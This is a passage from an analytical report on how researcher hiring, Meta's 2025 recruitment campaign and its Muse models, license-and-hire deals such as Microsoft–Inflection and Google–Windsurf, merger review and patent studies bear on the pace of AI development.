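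The people who stayed also deserve some of the credit. A lab can improve a model's coding a great deal after pretraining, and much of that work probably took place after the departures. An engineer told Nolan in August that coding had become a "big focus". Brin had been pressing staff to move faster since at least April, according to Cai, and had used his influence to steer resources to particular projects. The model came out about six months after that spring push, which fits a change of priorities better than it fits the arrival of a new manager in August.

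SemiAnalysis had dismissed the idea that replacing the old leaders might give Google a fresh start, because it blamed Google's problems on a bureaucratic and timid culture. The October result counts against the forecast but does not show that new leadership made the difference. Kavukcuoglu was in charge of model development during both the failure of Gemini 3.5 Pro and the success of Gemini 4, so his leadership alone cannot explain the change. A slow culture also does not explain how Google shipped four models in seven weeks, unless the culture changed very quickly. More chips for DeepMind might be part of the explanation, but Google has not published how its committee divided them.

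The summer's departures cannot have started the slump, because Google had neglected coding a year earlier and, as Cai reported, was already behind Anthropic in April, two months before the first of these people left. The slump more likely encouraged them to go. Any damage from losing them should appear in models whose design and pretraining began after August 2026, which Google may not release until well into 2027. The benefit to the labs that hired them will also take time to appear. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only five months after Shazeer announced his move, and Jumper planned to take time off before starting at Anthropic.

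## Meta's 2025 hiring campaign and what it produced

Google needed about two years to turn the merger of its two labs into a lead, even though many of the field's best researchers already worked there. In the summer of 2025, Meta tried a quicker method, offering researchers at other companies some of the highest pay in the technology industry's history and reorganising its AI work around those who accepted. Meta already had chips, money and an established research lab, so the campaign is a fairly direct test of what hiring adds when a firm has most of the other resources it needs.

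### Llama 4

Meta released the first two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. Llama was its family of open-weight models, which anyone could download, run and modify. Meta advertised that Maverick ranked second in LMArena's user-voted ranking, but it had entered a version tuned for conversation that the public could not download. The version it released ranked 32nd. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Meta later admitted using specialised versions to raise its scores. Critics also alleged that Meta had trained the models on test questions, which a Meta executive denied.

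A more basic weakness of Llama 4 was that it did not reason before answering. OpenAI had released a reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek had published a method for training one in January 2025. Meta did not release a reasoning model until April 2026.

### What Meta bought

In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49 percent non-voting stake in Scale AI, a company that supplies labs with training data written and labelled by people. Scale's co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, then 28, became Meta's first chief AI officer. The deal resembled an acquihire, but Meta also received a stake in a working business. The deal then damaged that business, since Google and OpenAI reportedly cut back their work with Scale once a competitor owned nearly half of it.

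Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, approached many researchers himself. Sam Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few senior people had received offers of that size. Ruoming Pang, who ran Apple's foundation-model team, reportedly accepted more than $200 million over several years, and Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, reportedly accepted $250 million over four years.

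The largest known offer shows how exaggerated such figures can be. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, turned down a package worth up to $1.5 billion. That total assumed the highest possible bonuses and an exceptional rise in Meta's shares, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by 凤凰网 in *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026). He joined Meta a few months later on terms that the company did not disclose.

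On 30 June, Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, which put Wang in charge of Meta's existing AI teams and a new group for the recruits, later named TBD Lab. His memo listed eleven new researchers and engineers, seven of them from OpenAI. Several had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, so they had already solved a problem that Meta's own staff had not.

These salaries were small compared with what Meta spent on chips and buildings. Its capital spending was about $72 billion in 2025, and in January 2026 it planned to spend $115–135 billion that year. MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) puts Meta's three-year AI plan at more than $600 billion in the United States alone. Fifty people on Deitke's reported terms would cost about $3.1 billion a year, or 4 percent of the 2025 figure. If they made all that equipment 5 percent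 more useful, the gain would exceed their pay. The threshold is higher in practice because part of the spending supported Instagram, Facebook and advertising. Still, the comparison explains why an incumbent with many chips can rationally pay a researcher far more than a start-up can.

### Muse Spark and its successors

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, just over nine months after Zuckerberg's announcement. It ranked fourth on Artificial Analysis's index, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Life After Llama*. It completed the tests with about 59 million tokens, compared with 116 million for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 158 million for Claude Opus 4.6. During training, Meta had penalised the model for reasoning at length. The model first improved by reasoning longer, then learned to shorten its reasoning, and then improved again by lengthening it.

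Muse Spark's strengths matched Meta's products. More than 1,000 physicians helped prepare its training data on health, a common subject of questions to chatbots, and in Meta's tests the model beat every rival on a hard health benchmark. It also did well at interpreting images. It was weak at coding, scoring 47 on a separate index where GPT-5.4 scored 57. Meta had deliberately made the model small. *Introducing Muse Spark* presents it as the first in a series in which each model tests the methods before the company trains a larger one.

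Four versions of Muse Spark appeared within five months. When Meta announced Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July, it claimed large gains in coding and tool use (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*). But the model trailed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a public coding leaderboard (Weiss, 2026, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*). By 2 September, Muse Spark 1.3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index, behind two Anthropic models (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall*), although Meta had given that version only to selected partners.

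Meta then released two larger models, Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October. Wonder Full was the closest Meta came to the top in 2026. Chen (2026) reported in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* that it came within two points of the leader and beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 56 to 53.

| Date in 2026 | Meta's model | Score | Leader's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
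| 8 April | Muse Spark | 52 | 57 (GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 5 |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 2 |
| November | Muse Wonder | 44 | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 21 |

*Meta's scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The tests changed between the dates, so only the gaps within each row are meaningful.*

Part of the fall in November came from new tests. When Artificial Analysis revised its index on 27 October, OpenAI and Anthropic held the first five places and a Google model came sixth with 50 points, so Wonder Full scored at most 50. In two weeks it went from three points ahead of GPT-6 Astra to at least seven behind, though neither model had changed.

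The revised index relies more on private questions, which now make up most of it, so Wonder Full's lower score could mean that Meta had tuned its models to public tests, a natural suspicion after Llama 4. But the revision also removed a large test of office work and added difficult science and coding tasks, so the model may instead have lost points because the index now gives more weight to its weakest areas. It still came first on one of the nine tests, which involves professional work with long documents.

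Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) addresses the same suspicion by comparing the models' scores on tasks Meta targeted in the later stages of training with their scores on tasks it did not. Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than the pattern for Muse Spark 1.3 predicted. Meta attributes this to Wonder Full's larger and stronger base model, which it trained at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power. If Meta is right, much of the improvement between September and October came from chips. However, Meta chose both sets of tasks and had reason to choose ones that favoured its models.

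The ordinary version of Wonder was expensive as well as weaker, costing $6.95 per task according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had scored 11 points more at less than a fifth of the cost. Meta did much better with small models. Muse Ember, released on 9 November, matched Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at a third of the cost. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) recommends it for routine steps that AI agents perform repeatedly. Ember is useful to a company with billions of users, but it does not advance frontier AI.

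### Departures and reorganisations

Some recruits soon left, including Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, who returned to OpenAI in August 2025 after less than a month. That same month, Meta divided the new organisation into four groups, reportedly its fourth reorganisation of AI work in six months. In October it cut about 600 jobs from the older research, product and infrastructure teams but spared TBD Lab, where most of the expensive recruits worked.

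Meta's executives also disagreed about what the new models were for. Bosworth and Chris Cox, Meta's product chief, reportedly wanted them to improve feeds and advertising with data from Instagram and Facebook, while Wang wanted to catch up with rival labs first. In March 2026, Zuckerberg created a separate applied AI group under Maher Saba, who reports to Bosworth. Kahn writes that many observers saw this as a hedge in case Wang's longer-term research failed. Weiss describes employees disoriented by the repeated changes, and engineers moving to the applied group for data-collection work that some found mind-numbing.

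The best-known person to leave was Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who had founded Meta's research lab, FAIR, in 2013. He announced in November 2025 that he would leave to start a company, later named AMI Labs. LeCun had long argued that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, and the new structure had put him under Wang. He later said that Wang learned quickly but had no research experience. Meta lost a famous advocate of a different approach, but LeCun's departure probably did little to slow the Muse models, which he would not have built.

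The 2025 campaign was only partly responsible for FAIR's decline. By May 2025, before Wang arrived, 11 of the 14 people who wrote the first Llama paper had already left Meta. The campaign did speed up a change in what Meta expected of the remaining researchers. FAIR had given scientists years to pursue their own questions and publish the answers, while Wang's lab had to catch up with competing products.

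In June 2026, the Financial Times spoke to current and former employees and to associates of Wang. Its report, carried in Ars Technica as *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026), called Muse Spark Meta's most credible model so far. It credited Wang with beginning to "eke out results", but also described early research problems, internal politics and criticism of his inexperience. The sources had reasons for bias, in Wang's favor among his associates and against him among people who had left or lost influence. The praise and the criticism are compatible, because an outsider can force through necessary changes and still make mistakes that an experienced researcher would have avoided.

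Tulloch's stay at Meta gives a rough idea of how long very high pay keeps people. He left in September 2026, after about eleven months. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported that he delayed leaving until the company launched its new Muse assistant. Meta got his help with several models but lost anything he might have contributed to the next generation. A few weeks earlier, Meta had hired another Thinking Machines co-founder, Luke Metz, who had returned to OpenAI only that year (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). When researchers change employers this often, a firm that concentrates talent has to keep paying to keep it.

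### Whether the hiring made Meta faster

The fairest comparison is with a Meta that had the same chips but kept its old team. In January 2025, months before Llama 4 failed, Zuckerberg said Meta would spend $60–65 billion that year on data centres and other equipment. Most of the year's extra compute would therefore have arrived without Wang or the new researchers.

Meta would probably have released another major model at about the same time without the hiring campaign. Llama 3 appeared in April 2024, Llama 4 a year later, and Muse Spark a year after that. Any evidence that the campaign sped Meta up would therefore have to come from Muse Spark's quality.

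Meta said that its rebuilt training methods reached Maverick's level of ability with less than a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI estimated that the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months up to 2023. At that rate, a tenfold saving takes around 27 months, and Meta achieved it in 12. This looks like a considerable acceleration, but progress across the field may also have been faster by 2025. Maverick was also a poor starting point, so some of the saving must have come from adopting methods that other labs already used.

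How much credit the hires deserve depends on whether Meta could have adopted those methods without them. DeepSeek's paper on reasoning was public for months before Meta released Llama 4, but the old team still released no reasoning model alongside it. Hires who had trained such models at OpenAI could supply what the paper left out. They may also have had the authority to abandon code and habits that the existing staff would have defended.

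Microsoft's experience is weak evidence for the same conclusion. Suleyman's team took 26 months to release a large reasoning model, while Meta took nine to rank fourth overall. But the partnership with OpenAI had held Microsoft back, whereas Meta had built large models for years and controlled its own computing.

The hiring probably sped up Meta's recovery, perhaps by six months to a year. This range is a judgement, since nobody knows what the old team would have built. The best evidence for the speedup is that Meta released a competitive reasoning model and then improved it four times in six months, after its existing staff had done neither in the previous year. The evidence that hiring can take an incumbent into the lead is much weaker. Meta came within two points of the lead on one version of the index, then fell well behind when the tests became harder and its rivals released new models.

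### The labs that lost people

OpenAI lost more of the researchers in Zuckerberg's memo than any other company, and its executives took the losses seriously enough to reconsider pay. It released GPT-5 less than six weeks later, but the work was almost finished when the researchers left, so the release is weak evidence of how their departure affected OpenAI. GPT-5.4 is better evidence, since it shared first place in April 2026, nine months after the departures. Google also lost people to Meta and still took the lead with Gemini 3 in November 2025.

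Large labs can replace most of the people they lose, and OpenAI hired far more people than it lost in 2025. Suppose a lab with 1,000 researchers lost twenty and replaced none. With the labour exponents of 0.25 and 0.55 used earlier, its output would fall by 0.5 to 1.1 percent, so it would lose two to four days of progress in a year. Even if each of the twenty did the work of five colleagues, the delay would be about nine to twenty-one days.

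Small teams are more vulnerable to departures. Pang's group at Apple had about 100 people, and several followed him to Meta. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next foundation models would be based on Gemini. Apple had been considering outside models before Pang left, so Meta's hiring may only have reinforced a decision that was already likely. Apple was also far behind the leading labs, so frontier development slowed little when it stopped trying to catch up.

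The hiring may therefore have sped up the field slightly, because it made Meta a more serious competitor without visibly holding back the labs it hired from. But those labs all had to pay more to keep their staff, which left less money for chips.

### Open models after Llama

The loss to researchers outside Meta is more certain, because Muse Spark, unlike Llama, was a closed model that they could not download. By March 2025, people had downloaded Llama models more than a billion times by Meta's count, and many companies and universities had built their work on them. At first, people could use Muse Spark only in Meta's own products, apart from a private preview for selected partners. *Life After Llama* called the change a significant loss for developers.

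Outsiders could not examine the model's internal workings, train it further or keep a fixed copy for later comparison. The leading labs lost little, as with Microsoft's hiring from Ai2. Even with Llama, researchers could not repeat the training, because Meta had never released the training data.

The break ended after sixteen months, on 10 August 2026, when Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that runs on a single consumer graphics card. Its permissive Apache 2.0 licence lets companies change and sell what they build with it (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). Zuckerberg also asked the US government to lower barriers to open models so that American ones could compete with China's, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). 智东西 reported that LeCun publicly welcomed the release, although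 he had left the company.

A much larger model, Muse Spark Open, followed on 15 October. It has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, and runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The licence restricts some commercial use. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the model as a version Meta had already replaced in September and describes tools that let outside researchers train it further.

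Meta now appears to open its older models and keep the best ones closed. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta intends to keep Muse Wonder proprietary. Outsiders still get more from Meta than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google offer from their strongest recent models, but they are left a generation behind. Many had turned elsewhere in the meantime. When Artificial Analysis revised its index twelve days after Muse Spark Open's release, the two highest-scoring models it listed with downloadable weights were both Chinese.

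## Deals that hire a start-up's team and license its technology

Meta recruited most of its researchers one by one, and the large labs they came from could replace them. In a license-and-hire deal, a large firm hires a start-up's founders and many of its researchers at once, and the start-up often stops training large models afterwards. Microsoft's deal with Inflection in March 2024 set the pattern, and Amazon and Google had made similar deals by early August. Lawyers often call these deals "reverse acquihires" because the company survives after its people leave.

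### How the money and the people move

The buyer pays the start-up a fee for a non-exclusive licence, which lets the buyer use the start-up's models, code or data while the start-up keeps ownership and can license them to others. The start-up passes most of the fee to its investors, for example by buying back their shares. The buyer also offers jobs to the founders and the researchers it wants, usually with stock paid out over several years. The remaining staff continue to run the company under a new chief executive, with its product and whatever cash is left.

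In its 2025 deal with Windsurf, a start-up that made an AI code editor, Google reportedly paid $2.4 billion, half of it to investors and half as pay for about 40 people. The pay averaged $30 million per person, although Windsurf's two founders reportedly got much of it. Microsoft had expected to spend a similar amount, $32 million per employee, on OpenAI's staff.

Founders who sit on a start-up's board have legal duties to the company, so its investors might sue them and their new employer if they simply left with its best staff. Paying the start-up for a licence reduces this risk. About $30 million of the $650 million Microsoft paid Inflection was reportedly for a promise not to sue over the hiring. The licence also protects the buyer if the new hires reuse methods they developed at the start-up.

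### Why buyers prefer these deals

These deals appeal to large firms partly because they are fast. The researchers start work within days, which leaves rivals little time to bid for them. By contrast, Google's ordinary purchase of Wiz, a security company, took about a year to complete because competition authorities had to approve it. OpenAI had reportedly agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, but Google announced its own deal with the company in July 2025, on the day OpenAI's exclusive right to negotiate expired.

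In the United States, the Hart–Scott–Rodino Act requires companies to notify the government of large purchases of shares or assets, and usually to wait at least 30 days before completing them. Job offers and non-exclusive licences do not normally count as purchases of assets. Cornerstone Research's *Acquihires and labor markets* reports a panel discussion in which lawyers and economists explained that these deals therefore generally need no notification. One panellist pointed out that buyers also avoid the start-up's liabilities and the parts of the business they don't want.

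Commentators disagree about how much of these deals' appeal comes from avoiding merger review. Fridman (2026), in a law review comment, argues that Microsoft and Inflection used the structure to escape regulation and achieved almost the same competitive effect as a merger. Competition on the Merits asks in *Do Reverse Acquihires Really Evade Antitrust Review?* whether avoiding antitrust review is the whole explanation. A buyer that wants only forty researchers would have reason to leave the other 250 employees behind even if no authority reviewed mergers.

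### Adept, Character.AI and Windsurf compared

| | Amazon and Adept | Google and Character.AI | Google and Windsurf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | June 2024 | August 2024 | July 2025 |
| Price | Not disclosed | Reportedly $2.7 billion | Reportedly $2.4 billion |
| Who moved | Five co-founders and others, about two-thirds of the staff | Both founders and others, about 30 of 130 staff | Both founders and others, about 40 of roughly 290 staff |
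| What the buyer shipped | Nova Act, a web-browsing agent, after 9 months | Gemini models that Noam Shazeer co-led | Antigravity, a coding tool, after 4 months |
| Company left behind | Kept working on agents for businesses | Kept its chatbot app but gave up training frontier models | Sold to Cognition within three days |

*Three license-and-hire deals.*

Adept, which was building agents that operate ordinary software, had raised more than $400 million. When its leaders left, the company said its original plan would have required raising much more money to pay for large models. Character.AI's interim chief executive said it had stopped competing to build such models because training them had become far too expensive. Both companies had an interest in making their deals look unavoidable, but Inflection had the same problem with costs, and all three were trying to match labs with much more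 compute. If they would soon have stopped building large models anyway, the field lost little when their researchers moved to firms that could afford the chips.

Windsurf's remaining business fared better after Google hired its founders, because its main product was an editor that could run other companies' models. Cognition, which makes a coding agent called Devin, acquired the product, the brand and the staff Google hadn't hired. Three weeks later, Cognition laid off about 30 of these employees and offered the others buyouts, but it kept selling the editor, so the field kept a competitor in coding tools.

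Google's two deals also brought it different skills. Shazeer is the best example of someone hired through such a deal who plausibly sped up a frontier model. The Windsurf team released Antigravity, a code editor, alongside Gemini 3 in November 2025, which was impressively fast for a new product. Yet by the following summer Google's engineers were complaining that its models trailed in coding, a problem that expertise in building editors cannot fix by itself.

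The leaders hired through these deals did not stay long. Shazeer announced his move to OpenAI after 22 months at Google, and Adept's former chief executive, David Luan, stayed at Amazon for about 20 months.

### What Amazon gained from Adept

Luan and his four co-founders joined an Amazon group working on what the company called AGI autonomy, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Hires Top Executives From AI Startup Adept for AGI Team* (2024). DeepLearning.AI's *Amazon Onboards Adept* reports that the group was to build agents that automate work in software, as Adept had been doing. Amazon gave Luan a small research lab in San Francisco that December.

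Nova Act is clearly linked to the hires because Luan's lab built it. Amazon introduced it in March 2025 and made it generally available that December. Amazon (2025) reported that it was 90 percent reliable on browser workflows that early customers had built for it, but this doesn't show how well the agent would work on an unfamiliar website. Still, the team had turned its speciality into a working product within a year and a half.

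The team Amazon hired from Adept did not stay together. Erich Elsen left after four months and went to Databricks, a data and AI company. Augustus Odena and Maxwell Nye left after about a year and became research scientists at Meta. Luan resigned in February 2026 to start something new. GeekWire found from LinkedIn profiles that Kelsey Szot was then the only co-founder still at Amazon. Bryan Silverthorn, another Adept recruit, was still leading research on training models for agents.

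In his farewell post, Luan wrote that Adept's people and technology "now drive computer-use efforts at every major lab". He had strong reasons to exaggerate, but the companies that hired his colleagues may have benefited slightly from their leaving Amazon.

Amazon reorganised its model research in December 2025. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, put Peter DeSantis, who had long run much of Amazon's cloud infrastructure, in charge of models, chips and quantum computing. In a published memo, Jassy also put Pieter Abbeel in charge of the team that builds the base model. Abbeel had joined Amazon through another license-and-hire deal, made in August 2024 with the robotics start-up Covariant. Amazon said it hired three of Covariant's founders and about a quarter of its employees, and licensed its robotics models.

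On 1 December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, a large open-weight model for coding and long tasks that has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion at a time. How close Ergo is to the best closed models depends on the test. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), ranked it as the best American open-weight model, about six months behind the best closed ones. According to Gillin (2026), in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*, DeSantis told Amazon's customers that Ergo was close to the latest closed models but not quite as good.

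| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, public coding test | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| AI SWE, Amazon's private coding test | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
| Ultra Long Horizon, Amazon's private test of very long tasks | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 44.9 |

*Percentage of tasks completed, as measured by Amazon.*

The private tests probably measure the gap between Ergo and closed models better, since Amazon (2026) kept the test data out of Ergo's training. But they may overstate Ergo's performance relative to other open models, because the tasks come from Amazon's own businesses. Ergo completed about a third as many very long tasks as Claude Opus 5.5.

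No public evidence connects Ergo to the people from Adept. Amazon's announcement credits its Frontier Model Research team and names nobody from the start-up. Matt Wood, the chief AI and technology officer of Amazon's cloud business, said that Ergo was the first product of a model "production line" begun about 11 months earlier (Fried (2026), in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*). That puts the start around January 2026, when three of Adept's five co-founders had already left and Luan was about to. Silverthorn's research on training agents might have contributed, since Ergo is designed to work alone for long periods.

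The timing fits Abbeel's appointment much better, so if any license-and-hire deal helped produce Ergo, it was more likely Covariant's. But any new manager would start a project a month after a reorganisation, and Amazon had its own chips and years of experience with its Nova models. Like Google, Amazon can also profit from AI without leading the field. Fried notes that Amazon can give Ergo away and still earn money by running it.

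### Merger review of a team

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation into the Inflection deal in July 2024, four months after the staff had moved. UK merger law covers taking over the activities of a business, even if nobody buys its shares. The CMA reasoned that the development team is the core of an AI business because the technology quickly becomes obsolete without further development. Acquiring a team with the relevant know-how could therefore count as a merger "even without further assets", according to TechRepublic's *UK Regulator Deems Microsoft and Inflection AI’s Partnership a Merger*. Microsoft had hired almost the whole team and also licensed Inflection's technology, so the CMA concluded that it could review the deal.

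The CMA then cleared the deal on 4 September. Its *Summary of phase 1 decision* found no realistic prospect that the deal would substantially lessen competition in either consumer chatbots or the large models behind them. CRA's *CMA clear Microsoft’s hiring of former Inflection employees after phase 1 review* explains that Microsoft faced plenty of other competitors in models and that Inflection had put little competitive pressure on it.

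The same reasoning would have made a transfer of OpenAI's staff to Microsoft in 2023 much harder to approve, because the collapse of the leading lab would have removed a major competitor. The CMA's test also concerns competition between companies, so a deal can pass it and still slow the work of the researchers who moved.

Other European authorities agreed that such deals can be mergers but did not block this one. The European Commission considered the deal a merger in September 2024, then dropped the case when the member states that had referred it withdrew their requests. Germany's authority reached a similar view that November but lacked jurisdiction because Inflection had done too little business there.

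American authorities have reportedly examined several of these deals but have taken little visible action. In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reportedly examined the Adept deal and looked into whether Microsoft had arranged the Inflection deal to avoid having to notify regulators. The Justice Department reportedly looked into Google's deal with Character.AI in 2025. On 16 January 2026, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that the agency would check whether companies were designing such deals to escape merger review, according to Consilium Law. Two weeks later, WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) advised companies to consider recording their reasons if they decided not to notify regulators of a large deal.

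In March, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia about its deal with Groq, a chip start-up, in which it had licensed Groq's technology and hired its key employees. They suggested that Nvidia might have broken a rule against structuring a deal to avoid notifying the antitrust authorities. HSF Kramer's *When is a transaction that avoids HSR a transaction for avoidance* (2026) discusses this rule, which lets the authorities judge a deal by its substance rather than its form. The senators' letter has no legal force, and the FTC does not appear to have challenged any license-and-hire deal in court.

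Fridman wants US regulators to go further and treat these deals as purchases of assets, so that companies would have to notify regulators in advance. This might affect the speed of AI development mainly through the wait, because a month's notice would give rivals time to make counter-offers and leave a start-up's staff unsure whom they would be working for. But a later review can do little about the hiring, because a court cannot order researchers back to their old jobs.

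### Hiring a whole lab by ordinary job offers

An incumbent could offer jobs to all of a start-up's staff without licensing its technology or paying its investors, as Microsoft did with OpenAI in 2023. California makes this unusually easy because, since 1872, it has refused to enforce most non-compete clauses, which forbid employees to join a competitor after they leave. Since 2024 the ban has also covered clauses signed in other states. The exception for owners who sell a business is hard to apply to license-and-hire deals because the buyer does not take over the company. To keep the people they hire, buyers rely on stock that employees forfeit if they leave early.

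California employers can still sue over how a rival recruits. The state's supreme court ruled in *Reeves v. Hanlon* (2004) that a company may hire a competitor's employees who are free to resign at any time, unless it does something independently unlawful in the process. A manager who secretly organises colleagues' departure while still on the payroll may breach a duty to the employer. Altman and Brockman had already left OpenAI when Microsoft announced their new jobs, which reduced the risk of such a breach.

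Trade secrets are a bigger obstacle. Researchers can take their general skills to a new employer but not confidential code, data or training recipes. Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, sued Uber in 2017 over files that an engineer had allegedly taken, and Uber settled the next year for shares worth about $245 million. A lab that hires hundreds of people from one competitor would have to keep them from using the competitor's secrets, which is hard when the staff remember them. Patel and Nishball thought OpenAI's staff might lose four to six months without their old files. A buyer might pay for a licence to avoid such a delay, even when it mainly wants the people.

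Labs also cannot protect themselves by agreeing not to recruit from each other. The US Justice Department regards such agreements as illegal restraints on competition for workers, and in 2010 it took action against Google, Apple and four other companies over them.

Elsewhere the law gives employers more power. The FTC tried to ban most non-compete clauses nationwide in 2024, but a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down and the agency stopped defending it the following year. English courts enforce these clauses if they are reasonable, and Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some departing staff in Britain on paid leave for up to a year. The lead in AI changes every few months, so much of a researcher's knowledge can go out of date in that time.

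## What happens to inventors' output after a large firm hires them

The cases so far involve only a few companies, whereas patent records cover hundreds of thousands of inventors, including many pairs whose careers were similar until one joined a large firm and the other did not. However, most of these inventors did not work on AI.

### Why a firm might pay for an idea and leave it unused

The economist Kenneth Arrow explained the replacement effect in 1962. A monopolist that introduces a better product gains only the difference between the new profit and the old, while a newcomer gains all of the new profit. The newcomer therefore has more reason to innovate, even if both companies would build the same thing at the same cost.

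Akcigit and Goldschlag (2023) extended this argument to hiring in *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?* In their model, a start-up employs an inventor whose idea would drive an incumbent out of its market, but the incumbent sometimes gets a chance to hire the inventor first. Suppose the incumbent earns 100 from its current product, and the improved product would earn 130 and cost 50 to develop. The start-up would develop it and make a profit of 80. The incumbent would rather leave the idea unused, because it would spend 50 to increase its earnings by only 30.

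But the incumbent loses its 100 if the start-up goes ahead. It can therefore outbid the start-up, which can pay the inventor 80 at most. If the incumbent and the inventor have equal bargaining power, they settle on 90. The inventor earns more, the incumbent keeps 10, and the better product never appears.

In general, if the current profit is π, the idea would raise it by a fraction λ, and development costs φ, the incumbent hires the inventor and shelves the idea when

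λπ < φ < (1 + λ)π.

If development cost only 20 in the example, the incumbent would build the product itself. The model therefore predicts that incumbents develop the most valuable ideas and shelve those that are expensive relative to the extra profit they bring.

### Akcigit and Goldschlag's comparison of job changers

To test the model, Akcigit and Goldschlag linked US patents to employment records and followed about 760,000 inventors from 2000 to 2016. They defined an incumbent as a firm at least 21 years old with at least 1,000 employees, and a young firm as one no more than five years old. Incumbents' share of inventors rose from 49 to 57 percent, while young firms' share fell from 14 to 7.5 percent. OpenAI, founded in 2015, would now fall between the two definitions. Inflection and Adept were closer in age to the young firms when their staff left.

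Akcigit and Goldschlag paired each inventor who joined a young firm with one who joined an incumbent in the same sector and quarter. For the patenting comparison, they also required the two to have had similar output in each of the previous four years. If several candidates qualified, they chose the one closest in age and past record. They followed both inventors for four years after the move.

The inventors who joined incumbents earned 12.6 percent more than their counterparts at young firms. They filed 6 percent fewer successful patent applications, and each application received 11 percent fewer citations from later patents. The study's headline figure, a 6 to 11 percent fall in innovative output, comes from these two results. The gap in applications grew to about 8 percent after four years. Goldschlag's later summary, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Older and Large Firms Produce More Patents*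 (2026), gives a smaller difference of about 4 percent in the number of patents.

The inventors at incumbents also cited their employer's earlier patents 38 percent more often, which suggests their work was more incremental. Large firms have more patents to cite, but in a simulation this accounted for only about a tenth of the difference.

The headline figure compares inventors who joined incumbents with those who joined young firms, so it does not show how either group would have done without moving. Patenting fell in both groups after the move, by about 21 percent at young firms and 27 percent at incumbents. Some of that fall was probably inevitable, because the sample included only people who had patented recently and few inventors patent every year.

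Akcigit and Goldschlag do not present their estimates as causal. Choo (2026) points out in *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* that researchers choose their employers, so comparing the groups cannot show what the same person would have produced elsewhere. Someone who joins a large firm for security, for example, may already have planned to take fewer risks. A shift of inventors into management does not explain the fall in patenting at incumbents, because managers were more common among inventors at young firms (31 percent) than at incumbents (23 percent).

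The evidence for shelving is weaker than the evidence for lower output. Patent counts don't show whether a firm uses an idea, because it can leave a patented idea unused or use one it never patented. Higher pay doesn't prove that firms hire defensively, since large employers often pay more for other reasons.

### What pharmaceutical mergers did to inventors

Akcigit and Goldschlag studied people who changed jobs, whereas an acquisition puts a firm's whole staff under a new owner at once. *Acquisitions, inventors' turnover, and innovation* (Ornaghi and Cassi, 2026) uses European patent applications to follow inventors through 513 acquisitions of pharmaceutical firms between 1988 and 2015. Inventors at the acquired firms were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to stop patenting than similar inventors elsewhere, and 12 to 19 points more likely to move to another company.

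Inventors in the most productive fifth were normally 18 percentage points less likely than others to stop patenting, but after an acquisition they were just as likely to stop.

Ornaghi and Cassi then matched each affected inventor with two others who had similar records and whose employers nobody had bought.

| What the inventor did | Patents in the next five years | Patents by matched inventors | Difference |
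|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped patenting | 0 | 3.07 | −100% |
| Moved to another company | 1.51 | 3.72 | −59% |
| Stayed (all) | 3.23 | 4.20 | −23% |
| Stayed and worked with the buyer's inventors | 4.43 | 4.54 | −2% |
| Stayed but did not work with them | 1.66 | 3.73 | −55% |

*Average patent output after pharmaceutical acquisitions, from Ornaghi and Cassi's data.*

Ornaghi and Cassi report smaller percentages than the table, about 30% for inventors who moved and 11% for those who stayed, because they divide the lost patents by combined output from before and after the deal. The table divides them by the matched inventors' output after the deal, which shows the fall more directly.

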